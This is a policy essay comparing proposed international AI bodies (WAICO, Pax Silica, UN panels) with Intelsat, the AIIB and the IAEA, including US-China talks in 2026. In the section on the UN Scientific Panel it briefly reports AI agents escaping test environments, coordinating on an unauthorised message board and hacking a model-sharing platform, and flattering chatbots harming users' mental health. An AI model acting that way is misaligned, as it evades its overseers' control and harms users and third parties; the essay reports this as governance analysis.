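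The group would still have some control over how people use the model. A fairly compressed version, with half a byte for each of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, needs 1,400 gigabytes of memory. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes, so holding the model takes at least 18 of them. Few people have that many at home, so most would rent them from cloud companies. Governments can require those companies to check their customers and cut off the dangerous ones. This would stop many criminals, but not a hostile state or a gang that can afford a few servers. Smaller models that fit on one machine will also improve.

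A delay is useful too. If an open-weight model reaches a dangerous level of ability six months after the best closed models, the group has six months to repair software or prepare hospitals. It can use that time only if the closed models' developers have found the danger and told someone, so testing and incident reports matter even when the group can't control the next release.

A group must include the makers of open-weight models to stop a dangerous release, but including them isn't enough. China is a member of WAICO, yet WAICO has no rule on what Chinese companies may publish. American companies also publish weights. Chatham House mentions Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 and a call by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for lower American barriers to open-source AI. A common rule would have to set out which test results should stop a developer from publishing a model, and it would have to apply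 in both countries. Otherwise each government would fear losing the world market to the other's companies.

### The example of nuclear suppliers

Supporters of a small group sometimes point to nuclear exports, where a few suppliers acted first and others followed. In 1974 India set off a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year seven supplier states began meeting in London, and they agreed to attach conditions to nuclear exports, including international inspections in the buyer's country. These meetings grew into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, including China, which joined in 2004.

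The group's guidelines are not legally binding, and each member applies them through its own export laws, as Pax Silica's members would have to. The supply of advanced chips depends on fewer countries than the supply of nuclear technology did, which should make coordination easier. China is unlikely to replace foreign chips soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory.

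But the seven original suppliers included the Soviet Union. The United States negotiated with its main rival during the Cold War because both wanted fewer countries to have nuclear weapons. The example therefore supports starting with the few states that matter most, even when they are rivals.

The suppliers also restrained other countries rather than themselves. The combined American and Soviet arsenals kept growing for another decade. Much of the danger from frontier AI comes from the leading developers' own models, and export controls on chips do not stop a laboratory in California from acting recklessly.

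Inspectors can weigh and seal nuclear material, and the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same. But model weights are a file that someone can copy in hours, and the computing power needed for a given ability falls every year. Chips are physical objects, but companies make millions of them for ordinary commercial uses, which makes smuggled ones easier to hide. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with chip smuggling. Investigators can learn a lot from mismatched records like these without anyone's permission, but usually only after the chips have gone.

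Other countries also accepted the suppliers' conditions as part of a wider bargain. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology and committed the nuclear powers to pursuing disarmament. Many developing countries still came to see the Suppliers Group as a cartel. They had more reason to think so after 2008, when the group, under American pressure, exempted India from its rules even though India had never joined the treaty. A group of chip suppliers that offered other countries nothing and made exceptions for friendly countries would face the same complaint sooner.

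### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed it again in 2026, mostly alongside trade. In September, their negotiating teams had "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" on AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, during President Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents.

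ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the American side, the two presidents had agreed on "Super Intelligence". President Trump uses that term for AI in general, so the difference seems to be a matter of preference. It could cause problems if officials have to decide whether an accident with an ordinary chatbot is an "SI incident".

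Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He described the channel as a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

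Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to address security risks together. They agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), though it is unclear what these would require. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

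Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This is broader than the November 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, because "involved" could describe an officer who approves a hundred targets in a minute and hardly controls the decision.

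BigGo Finance reported that the United States tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the large issues that the presidents left unresolved. Analysts told CNA that the new restrictions would test the improvement in relations (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). In Barrett's terms, the United States is withholding a benefit but not offering it in exchange for safer conduct, so China has no reason to change how its developers behave.

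The two countries that matter most are discussing testing and incident reporting, two of the requirements for governing frontier AI. That is more than WAICO or Pax Silica has done, but the talks have produced no common rules, verification or penalties, and either president could end them. One government could test the channel by sending a made-up alert through it and timing how long a useful reply takes.

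### A coalition first, or a deal with China first?

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues for starting with democracies, on the grounds that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. A lead could also help with safety, because developers who are well ahead can spend a few months on tests without worrying that a rival will overtake them. Allies can also agree on those tests faster than rivals can.

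*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) proposes the opposite approach, a treaty that would start with a coalition led jointly by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic by default. Members would limit how much computing power anyone may use to train a model, and they would track AI chips to verify compliance. Verification is central because the treaty is designed for parties that don't trust each other.

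Velasco and colleagues propose a core track for the AI summits that falls somewhere in between, since it should include both the United States and China. The leading AI companies would also take part, as observers if only countries can be members. They would bring knowledge of how the newest models work, but they would also be helping to discuss rules for themselves, so observer status seems safer.

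How far a coalition can go without China depends largely on how far ahead it is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If American developers led by six months, one 90-day wait would use up half of that lead, and two would use up all of it unless Chinese developers slowed down as well. Export controls might extend the lead, but a coalition acting alone could still delay only a limited number of times before losing it. If China accepted the same waits, neither country would lose its position by waiting.

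In his plan, Amodei asks the American government for measures it could adopt alone: mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and the power to block risky training. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which called on the United States to back an international effort to develop tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The two requests complement each other, because the government can require tests of American companies now, while a slowdown that outlasts the American lead needs tools for checking what others do.

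A serious disadvantage of starting with allies is that a coalition formed to pull ahead has a reason to go faster. Its members would find it hard to tell voters both that they need to beat China to superintelligence and that they should delay their best models. China would respond to the first aim by putting more money into its own chips. A coalition could avoid part of this problem by publishing the terms on which China could join or get chips, which Pax Silica has not done.

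Starting with China has disadvantages too. Negotiations could take years, and China might use them to argue for an end to export controls while its companies caught up. The two governments might agree on rules that suit their own companies and leave other countries exposed to the risks. Even a sincere agreement would need a way to verify compliance without revealing developers' secrets, and neither side yet has a reliable one.

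These problems are good reasons to test American and European models without waiting for a treaty, but not good reasons to delay talks with China. The coalition would lose little of its lead if it ran domestic tests alongside development, and the results would give American negotiators something to offer. Exchanging incident warnings also requires little trust, because each side can decide what to include.

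A bargain over chips would be harder. The United States could offer to sell China a fixed number of advanced chips for data centres that accept location checks and foreign inspectors, if similar American data centres accepted Chinese inspectors. American officials would worry about the chips helping China's army, and companies in both countries would worry about spies. A trial with one data centre on each side, and no frontier model in either, would reduce both worries and show whether the inspections work. If China rejected even this trial, the case for a coalition without it would be much stronger.

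## Do organisations founded by one state outgrow their founder?

Pax Silica and WAICO are both young, and each depends heavily on its lead state. Several older bodies began in the same position. An organisation has outgrown its founder when the other members can make and carry out a decision the founder opposes. By that standard, the satellite organisation Intelsat and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) both partly outgrew the United States. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank has not outgrown China, although it does not simply do what China wants.

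### Intelsat: from 61% of the votes to about 20%

In the early 1960s the United States was far enough ahead in communications satellites to build a global system alone, but in 1964 it founded Intelsat with ten other countries. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gave each member votes in proportion to its share of the costs. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Comsat, a private company that the US Congress had created, managed the satellites.

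On fourteen important matters, such as budgets and large contracts, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 points. With the United States at 61, a proposal needed 73.5. The other members had only 39 between them, so they could not pass one without the United States. The United States could reach 69.5 with Canada, Australia and Japan, but it also needed at least one European country. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the margin on some of these matters fell to 8.5 points, and the votes of those three allies were then just enough.

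Newcomers together could hold at most 17% of the votes, and everyone else's share would shrink in proportion. The American share therefore could not fall below 61% × 0.83, or about 51%.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from a research group that studies advanced AI, gives several reasons why the United States shared control of the satellite network Intelsat. The US government wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in the space race and influence in developing countries, and a system imposed by one country would have been poor propaganda. The United States also needed other governments to build or allow ground stations. The likely alternative was a network run by the telephone company AT&T, which would mostly have served rich countries.

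The United States also cared more about the early decisions, especially the type of satellite, than about later ones. European governments expected their bargaining position to improve as their technology caught up, so they accepted temporary American control in return for a promise to renegotiate. The 1964 agreement required a report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and a conference, called by the United States, within three months of that report.

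The United States was reluctant to give up control of Intelsat. In a 1968 White House memo, *INTELSAT Conference*, the Office of Telecommunications Management warned that an assembly where votes did not depend on use of the system might make decisions "to the detriment of the largest users". It also advised refusing to launch any foreign satellite that might undermine Intelsat. This was a serious threat because only the United States could offer the Europeans a launch at the time.

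Abbott Washburn, who became the chief American negotiator, recalled that the Intelsat talks took 27 months (COMSAT History Project, *Interview with Abbott Washburn*, 1985). Intelsat had 69 members when the talks began, and most wanted it to stop being "very much a creature of the United States", as Washburn put it. Comsat had the most to lose, but he recalled that its managers saw change as inevitable because more countries kept joining. The breakthrough came in May 1970 from Japan and Australia, two of the allies whose votes the United States had counted on in 1964.

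The permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971), took effect in 1973. It created an assembly in which each state had one vote. On the board, which ran the business, votes still depended on use of the satellites, but no member could cast more than 40%. A proposal needed either two-thirds of these weighted votes or the support of all but three governors, regardless of their voting weight. On a board of 20, 17 governors could therefore overrule the United States and two others. Comsat stayed on as manager under contract until 1979, when Intelsat's own staff took over.

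| Year | American share of Intelsat | Members |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 61% | 11 |
| 1969 | Over 50% | 69 |
| 1973 | Capped at 40% of board votes | About 80 |
| 1985 | 23% | 109 |
| 1997 | 18% | 141 |
| 1999 | About 22% | 143 |

By 1985 the American share of votes was so far below the 40% cap that the cap no longer mattered. It had fallen because votes were based on use, and other countries were using the satellites more. The later figures come from the Cato Institute's *Great Satellite Shootout*, *Testimony of Acting Associate Administrator Gleason on International Satellite Reform* (1997) and Katkin's *Communication Breakdown?* (2005).

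That year the members also opposed their founder. President Reagan had decided to allow private American satellites to compete with Intelsat. In January 1985 Intelsat passed a resolution urging members not to take part in such transatlantic systems, and Katkin reports that all 109 members except the United States supported it. Richard Colino, Intelsat's director general at the time, was an American who had worked for Comsat. His case suggests that the nationality of an organisation's head matters less than who can appoint and dismiss that person.

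Despite the resolution, American regulators authorised a competitor, which launched its first satellite in 1988. Intelsat had a formal procedure for judging whether a rival system would do it significant economic harm, and had approved several regional systems under that procedure. But Katkin notes that Intelsat did not use it to veto the transatlantic systems. According to Washburn, a finding against them would only have been a recommendation.

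In the 1990s, Congress wanted to privatise Intelsat. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (1999) conceded that the United States "can influence, but not control" Intelsat. The committee proposed barring it from selling directly to American customers until it privatised. Intelsat's managers had their own reason to agree, because slow decisions by consensus made it hard to compete with private satellites and undersea cables. Intelsat became a private company in 2001. The United States had lost most of its votes by then, but it still controlled access to the world's most valuable telecommunications market.

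### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank: a veto that has lasted

China's president, Xi Jinping, proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2013, and it opened in Beijing in January 2016 with 57 founding members. China subscribed about $30 billion of its $100 billion capital and received 26% of the votes. Electing a president, raising the bank's capital or changing its charter requires the support of two-thirds of the members, with at least 75% of the votes. The other members together hold 74%, one percentage point too few, so China can veto any of these decisions.

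The Obama administration urged its allies to stay out, saying that the bank might lower standards for the environment and for awarding contracts. Britain announced on 12 March 2015 that it would join, and an American official complained to the Financial Times of "constant accommodation" of China. The British finance minister, George Osborne, presented the decision as an opportunity for British business in Asia. Founding members also had a say in the charter, and countries had until the end of March to become one. France, Germany and Italy followed within a week. Hungary and Ireland joined in 2017, and Belgium and Greece in 2019. The United States and Japan have stayed out.

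European members have had more effect on the conduct of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank than on who controls it. The bank adopted environmental and social standards much like those of the World Bank, and financed most of its first projects jointly with older lenders. India, which has a tense relationship with China, is the bank's second-largest shareholder and largest borrower. The bank froze its business with Russia in 2022, although China opposed sanctions.

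China's share of the votes, however, is still about 26%. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal survey, puts Britain's at around 3% and the Netherlands' at 1%. Votes at the bank depend mainly on capital rather than use, so China's share hasn't fallen as the American share of Intelsat did. If new members received votes equal to 4% of the present total, China's share would drop to 25% (26 ÷ 104), and China would lose its veto. But a country as large as Japan would need new shares, and issuing enough of them would probably require raising the bank's capital, which China can block.

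The bank's presidency has also stayed with China. Both its first president, Jin Liqun, and Zou Jiayi, who succeeded him in January 2026, are former Chinese vice-ministers of finance.

In June 2023 Bob Pickard, a Canadian who ran the bank's communications, resigned and left China, saying that members of the Communist Party dominated the bank. Canada froze its dealings with the bank the same day. The bank called the accusation baseless, and its internal review found no evidence for it. In December Canada extended the freeze indefinitely and widened its own inquiry.

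Neither side's evidence is strong, because Pickard was one employee and the bank was investigating itself. But the bank's directors don't live in Beijing, so they can't easily see who influences the staff from day to day. An outside investigation with access to staff and records would have been more convincing than either account. The same question could arise about WAICO's Secretariat in Shanghai, and counting votes in its Council would not show who influences the staff there.

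### The IAEA: a rival inside from the start

President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency to the United Nations in December 1953. Countries with nuclear material would give some to the agency, which would make it available for peaceful uses such as power and medicine. The Soviet Union at first would not discuss the idea without a ban on nuclear weapons, so the United States began drafting a charter with its allies. By 1956 the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil had joined the drafting group, and the agency came into being in July 1957.

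The International Atomic Energy Agency's charter gives each member one vote. To take effect, it needed 18 ratifications, including at least three from among the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada, so the agency could not start without most of the countries that mattered. The board, which makes most of the important decisions, now has 35 seats. Thirteen are for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the rest. Nuclear powers are therefore nearly certain of a seat but have no veto.

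The first director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency was an American congressman, Sterling Cole. A Swede, Sigvard Eklund, replaced him in 1961 over Soviet objections, and no American has held the post since.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's powers of inspection grew slowly. At first it could inspect only projects that it had assisted or that governments had placed under its supervision. The Soviet Union was hostile to inspections until about 1963, when it came to see them as a way to keep other countries, above all West Germany, from getting the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 then required members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, and in 1997 the agency adopted a stronger model agreement that gave them access to more sites and information.

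The International Atomic Energy Agency has openly contradicted its founder, the United States. In March 2003 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that documents about alleged Iraqi uranium purchases were not authentic. The American government had relied on the allegation in its case for war, and it invaded Iraq anyway. It later opposed a third term for ElBaradei, but found little support and gave up in 2005.

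The agency is independent but has no power over American nuclear weapons. The United States and the four other nuclear-weapon states under the 1968 treaty also choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. An AI agency on this pattern could become quite independent of the American or Chinese government and still have no authority over that country's AI developers. It could also take too long to develop. Fifteen years passed between Eisenhower's speech and the treaty that made inspections general, whereas a frontier AI model is out of date within a year or so.

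### What made the difference

The three histories suggest four conditions that help members gain independence from a founder. The table compares these conditions with the position of WAICO and Pax Silica in late 2026.

| Condition | Intelsat | Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank | IAEA | WAICO | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder can lose a vote | Increasingly, from 1973 | Not on the biggest decisions | Yes | Yes, on paper | No votes |
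| Independent staff | From 1979 | Disputed | Yes | Not yet known | No; the State Department runs it |
| Benefit hard to get elsewhere | Global satellite links | Weak, since other banks lend | Inspections that rivals trust | Weak so far | Secure chip supply, but mostly through separate deals |
| Founder's rivals are members | Soviet Union only in 1991 | India, but not the United States | Soviet Union from the start | No major AI rival | No |

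Weighted votes can help an organisation get started. Forethought's overview finds that they make powerful states more willing to join but leave weaker ones more exposed to exploitation. The weights at Intelsat changed as other countries used the system more, while those at the Chinese-led bank barely change. WAICO avoids the problem by giving members equal votes from the beginning. It needs only three ratifications, but that need not stop it from outgrowing its founder, since Intelsat's founding agreement needed only two governments to take effect. However, Intelsat's members had a written promise that they could renegotiate the terms within about five years, and neither WAICO nor Pax Silica is known to have made a similar promise.

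Staff matter because members can't supervise everything themselves. While Comsat managed Intelsat, it prepared the budgets, recommended the satellites and chose most of the contractors. A government that disagreed had to challenge the company that knew the most about the system. The State Department has a similar advantage in Pax Silica, and no committee of members oversees it as one oversaw Comsat. It is still unclear who will staff WAICO.

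A benefit that members can't get elsewhere gives them a reason to stay and negotiate better terms. Countries that disliked American control of Intelsat had no other global satellite network to join. WAICO offers training places and open-weight models, but members can mostly get these elsewhere, so a dissatisfied government may stop attending. Pax Silica has more to offer, but the United States makes the important agreements with one country at a time, which leaves each government with less bargaining power. European governments negotiated over satellites as a bloc in the 1960s to avoid this problem.

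Having the founder's main rival as a member seems to matter more for an organisation's power to inspect than for its independence from the founder. Intelsat's members took control from the United States nearly two decades before the Soviet Union joined. But the IAEA probably could not have inspected countries on both sides of the Cold War if one superpower had stayed out. Neither WAICO nor Pax Silica includes its founder's main rival in AI, so either could become more independent and still be unable to inspect the rival's laboratories.

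The founder also has to need something from the members. The United States needed foreign ground stations for Intelsat, and the IAEA was useful to it only if other countries let inspectors in. China wants diplomatic support from WAICO's members, which gives them some leverage, but Chinese companies can sell to them without WAICO. The United States needs Dutch chipmaking machines, South Korean memory and Taiwanese chips, and Forethought points out that the country depends on allies more for AI than it did for satellites.

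So WAICO has the better rules, but Pax Silica's members have more bargaining power. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could use that power to ask for a fixed date on which to negotiate votes and a shared staff, as the Europeans did with Intelsat in 1964. Washington might refuse, because it agreed to share control of Intelsat when everyone expected its technological lead to shrink, but its share of the world's AI computing power is still growing.

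### Survivors and failures

These three organisations may be famous because they lasted, and organisations that failed may have had the same features. The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 had ceased to exist by 2015. The three cases show that a founder can lose control, but not how often this happens, and the four conditions are guesses that fit a few histories.

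Intersputnik, the Soviet answer to Intelsat, is a useful check on those guesses. The Soviet Union and eight other communist countries founded it in 1971, with headquarters in Moscow. Its rules were more equal than Intelsat's. Any state that shared its aims could join, and each member had one vote. If the board failed to agree unanimously, it could decide by a two-thirds majority, so on paper the other members could outvote Moscow from the start.

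Intersputnik never became independent of Moscow while the Soviet Union existed. It had no satellites of its own and used Soviet ones, so members who outvoted Moscow would have had no satellites to operate. Most countries that wanted international links could get better ones from Intelsat, and Intersputnik stayed small. The Soviet Union itself joined Intelsat in July 1991.

Like Intersputnik, WAICO combines equal votes and a two-thirds rule with a headquarters in the founder's country and technology that will probably come mostly from the founder. But it begins with 38 founding members rather than nine, and China's AI models are far more competitive than Soviet satellites were. Members can also keep open-weight models after a quarrel with China, which Intersputnik's members could not do with Soviet satellites. WAICO's members would be in a much stronger position if its training taught their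 engineers to adapt and run those models on computers that China doesn't control.

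## How do these groups relate to the United Nations?

Neither WAICO nor Pax Silica is part of the United Nations, although nearly all of their members are. China presents WAICO as a way of supporting the UN's work on AI, while the American government rejects any UN governance of AI. Nobody can fully test China's claim until WAICO starts work, but the UN has had its own AI bodies since 2025, and the way China, its partners and the United States have treated them provides some evidence.

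### The Scientific Panel

The two main UN bodies on AI originated in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on technology that the General Assembly adopted in September 2024 as part of the Pact for the Future. The Assembly set up both bodies in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, which governments and others discuss at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI.

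The Secretary-General picked the Panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality, so neither the United States nor China can fill the Panel with its own experts.

The General Assembly appointed the Panel's members on 12 February 2026, after the United States insisted on a recorded vote. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 countries did not vote. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

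Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, saying that this person helped manage a large state-owned bank. Members serve "in a personal capacity", but that doesn't mean much if a government owns their employer. As a partial remedy, Britain suggested that the members agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

The Panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, less than five months after the appointments. The Panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the report's main findings. The Panel found that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks doubles about every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling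 them lag behind. It also documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health.

China's delegate had urged the Panel to treat capacity building as a "core issue". The report argues that the gap between rich and poor countries comes from unequal influence over how AI develops as well as unequal access. But it also covers safety and human rights at length, so China evidently didn't set the agenda.

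The co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. This makes it harder to dismiss the report as an attempt to regulate AI, but it leaves governments to work out what to do. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and others state in the title of an article, listed by Tanner and colleagues, that the report does not establish the Panel's independence.

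In September the Panel published a brief on AI agents. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the brief described how agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither WAICO nor Pax Silica is known to have published anything comparable about a frontier AI accident.

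### The Global Dialogue

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries took part, along with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 companies, research institutes, charities and other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

It produced a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging:

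- AI can help development, provided that governments weigh the opportunities against the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to bring them together.

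Governments did not negotiate this text, and it is not binding. Most of it is too general for anyone to oppose. Even the last point is only that the UN is a good place to hold meetings.

Tanner and colleagues report that the consultations beforehand drew over 1,500 written submissions, and that governments were the only group to rank capacity building first. Most other groups put safety first. WAICO's work programme therefore matches what most governments say they want. Companies, researchers and campaigners could at least speak in Geneva, but the rankings suggest that a body in which only governments have a say will tend to neglect safety, whoever leads it.

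A second session will take place in New York in May 2027, at the same time as a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. The Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that, although the Panel's members serve until February 2029. If the Assembly doesn't renew the mandate, the UN will have scientists reporting on AI but no regular meeting where governments discuss the reports.

### How WAICO could get a legal link to the UN

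WAICO's promise to follow the purposes of the UN Charter doesn't make it a UN body. NATO's 1949 founding treaty also affirms those purposes, but NATO is separate from the UN. Registering the WAICO treaty with the UN, as the Charter requires once a treaty is in force, would not change this, because the UN registers thousands of treaties without endorsing their contents.

An international organisation can form a real link in several ways.

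| Link | How an organisation gets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised agency | Agreement with the UN's Economic and Social Council, which the General Assembly approves | International Telecommunication Union (ITU) |
| Related organisation | Separate agreement with the UN, usually with the Assembly's approval | International Atomic Energy Agency, 1957 |
| Observer | Resolution of the Assembly | Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, 2004; Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, 2018 |

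No state can veto any of these decisions, because the veto exists only in the Security Council. The United States therefore could not block a link by itself if most other countries wanted one. It could probably delay observer status, since the Assembly's legal committee prefers to decide such requests by consensus. But the Chinese-led bank became an observer less than three years after it opened, which is an encouraging precedent for WAICO.

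Observer status would let WAICO attend Assembly meetings and speak there, but the UN would still not see what happens inside WAICO. The UN would learn more under an agreement like the atomic agency's, because that agency sends the Assembly a report every year and member states debate it. If WAICO had to do the same, countries outside it could question its officials about training, suppliers and standards. China says it wants the UN to play the primary role in AI, and it could easily show this by offering such an agreement soon after the treaty enters into force.

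### Did Guterres endorse WAICO?

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing ceremony on 16 July and spoke at the World AI Conference the next day. In *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*, Guterres (2026) said China's 2023 initiative on AI governance had been a strong message of Chinese commitment and leadership, and called WAICO "its natural development". He also called China's open-source strategy an enormous success.

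That was his only mention of WAICO in the speech. He said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" and that every nation needs a seat at the table, by which he meant the UN's own Dialogue. He asked for support for two UN projects, a network of training centres and a fund, but did not ask any country to join WAICO. He also called for common approaches to testing AI systems and for the protection of human rights, neither of which is among WAICO's priorities.

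The Chinese account of Guterres's meeting with Foreign Minister Wang Yi is warmer. According to *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Guterres "spoke highly" of the plan for WAICO and said the UN would support it in playing an important role. He may well have said so in private, but governments choose what to include in such accounts, and his published speech is better evidence of what he was willing to say publicly.

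Guterres's presence therefore welcomed WAICO politically but did not endorse it as the place to govern AI. The welcome was valuable to China because a Secretary-General rarely attends the founding of an organisation that a major power is boycotting. Guterres could not give WAICO a UN mandate, which only a body of member states can do. His term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor can take a different view.

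### WAICO as a complement to the UN

WAICO would complement the UN if it worked with the UN's AI bodies and supplied something they lack, most obviously money. In November 2026, Zambia complained that nobody had secured the funds for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the second Dialogue. WAICO could pay for their delegates' flights and for advisers to prepare them, which would cost very little.

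It is less clear how WAICO and the UN would divide training. More than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres for the UN-supported network that Guterres promoted in Shanghai. He was also preparing recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, with a target of $3 billion that he had named in February. WAICO plans to train the same officials from the same countries. If China offered some of its 5,000 training places through the UN network and paid into the fund, WAICO and the UN could divide the work sensibly. If it kept its money for WAICO, a ministry with two AI specialists would have to choose which courses to attend, and would probably choose those of the better-funded programme.

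China's record supports the claim that it wants to work through the UN. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions devoted to AI, both by consensus. The United States drafted the March resolution, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, which called on governments not to use AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. China drafted the July resolution, on capacity building. It called for help with skills and infrastructure, and for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, a mild criticism of American export controls. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution.

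The United States and China were recently able to agree on broad principles for civilian AI. Agreement was easier because neither country's resolution is binding. Both resolutions also avoided the difficult questions, since the American one does not require governments to let others test their models and the Chinese one does not require them to sell chips.

China then organised support for its resolution. In December 2024, China and Zambia launched the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which holds meetings and seminars at the UN. The Assembly had adopted the resolution five months before the group first met, although Basu writes that the group tabled it.

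Groups close to China have also backed the UN. In September 2025, leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation declared support for the UN's "central role" in AI decision-making and welcomed the Group of Friends, according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. The BRICS leaders had taken a similar position that July. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that in October 2026 China published a "Xiong'an Vision" for global governance, which again called for AI rules centred on the UN.

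Basu explains China's enthusiasm less generously, arguing that Beijing increasingly believes it can control the UN. China does have advantages there. It has a veto in the Security Council, and developing countries, many of which borrow from it, have most of the votes in the General Assembly. But China's support can strengthen the UN even if it is self-interested. The Panel's report is a small sign that the UN is harder to control than Beijing may think.

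### WAICO as a competitor

Much of the coverage of the Shanghai conference presented WAICO as a competitor, usually of the United States. *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026), for example, described Xi's vision as a challenge to American dominance. That is a fair reading of the speech, but China could compete with the United States without competing with the UN, and could work closely with Guterres while doing so.

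A group would compete with the UN if it drew governments away from UN meetings or issued rules that conflict with those of UN agencies. There is no sign that these groups are drawing governments away. The Dialogue had 163 delegations, and China's ambassador in Geneva spoke there ten days before the WAICO signing.

Conflicting rules are more likely, because the ITU already works on technical standards and WAICO's treaty lets it do so too. China has long been active in the ITU, where it has to persuade American and European engineers as well as friendly governments. If Chinese companies failed to get a standard approved there, they might take it to WAICO in Shanghai, where no American or European engineers would be present to object. WAICO could avoid this by leaving new standards to the ITU and helping its members take part in the ITU's committees.

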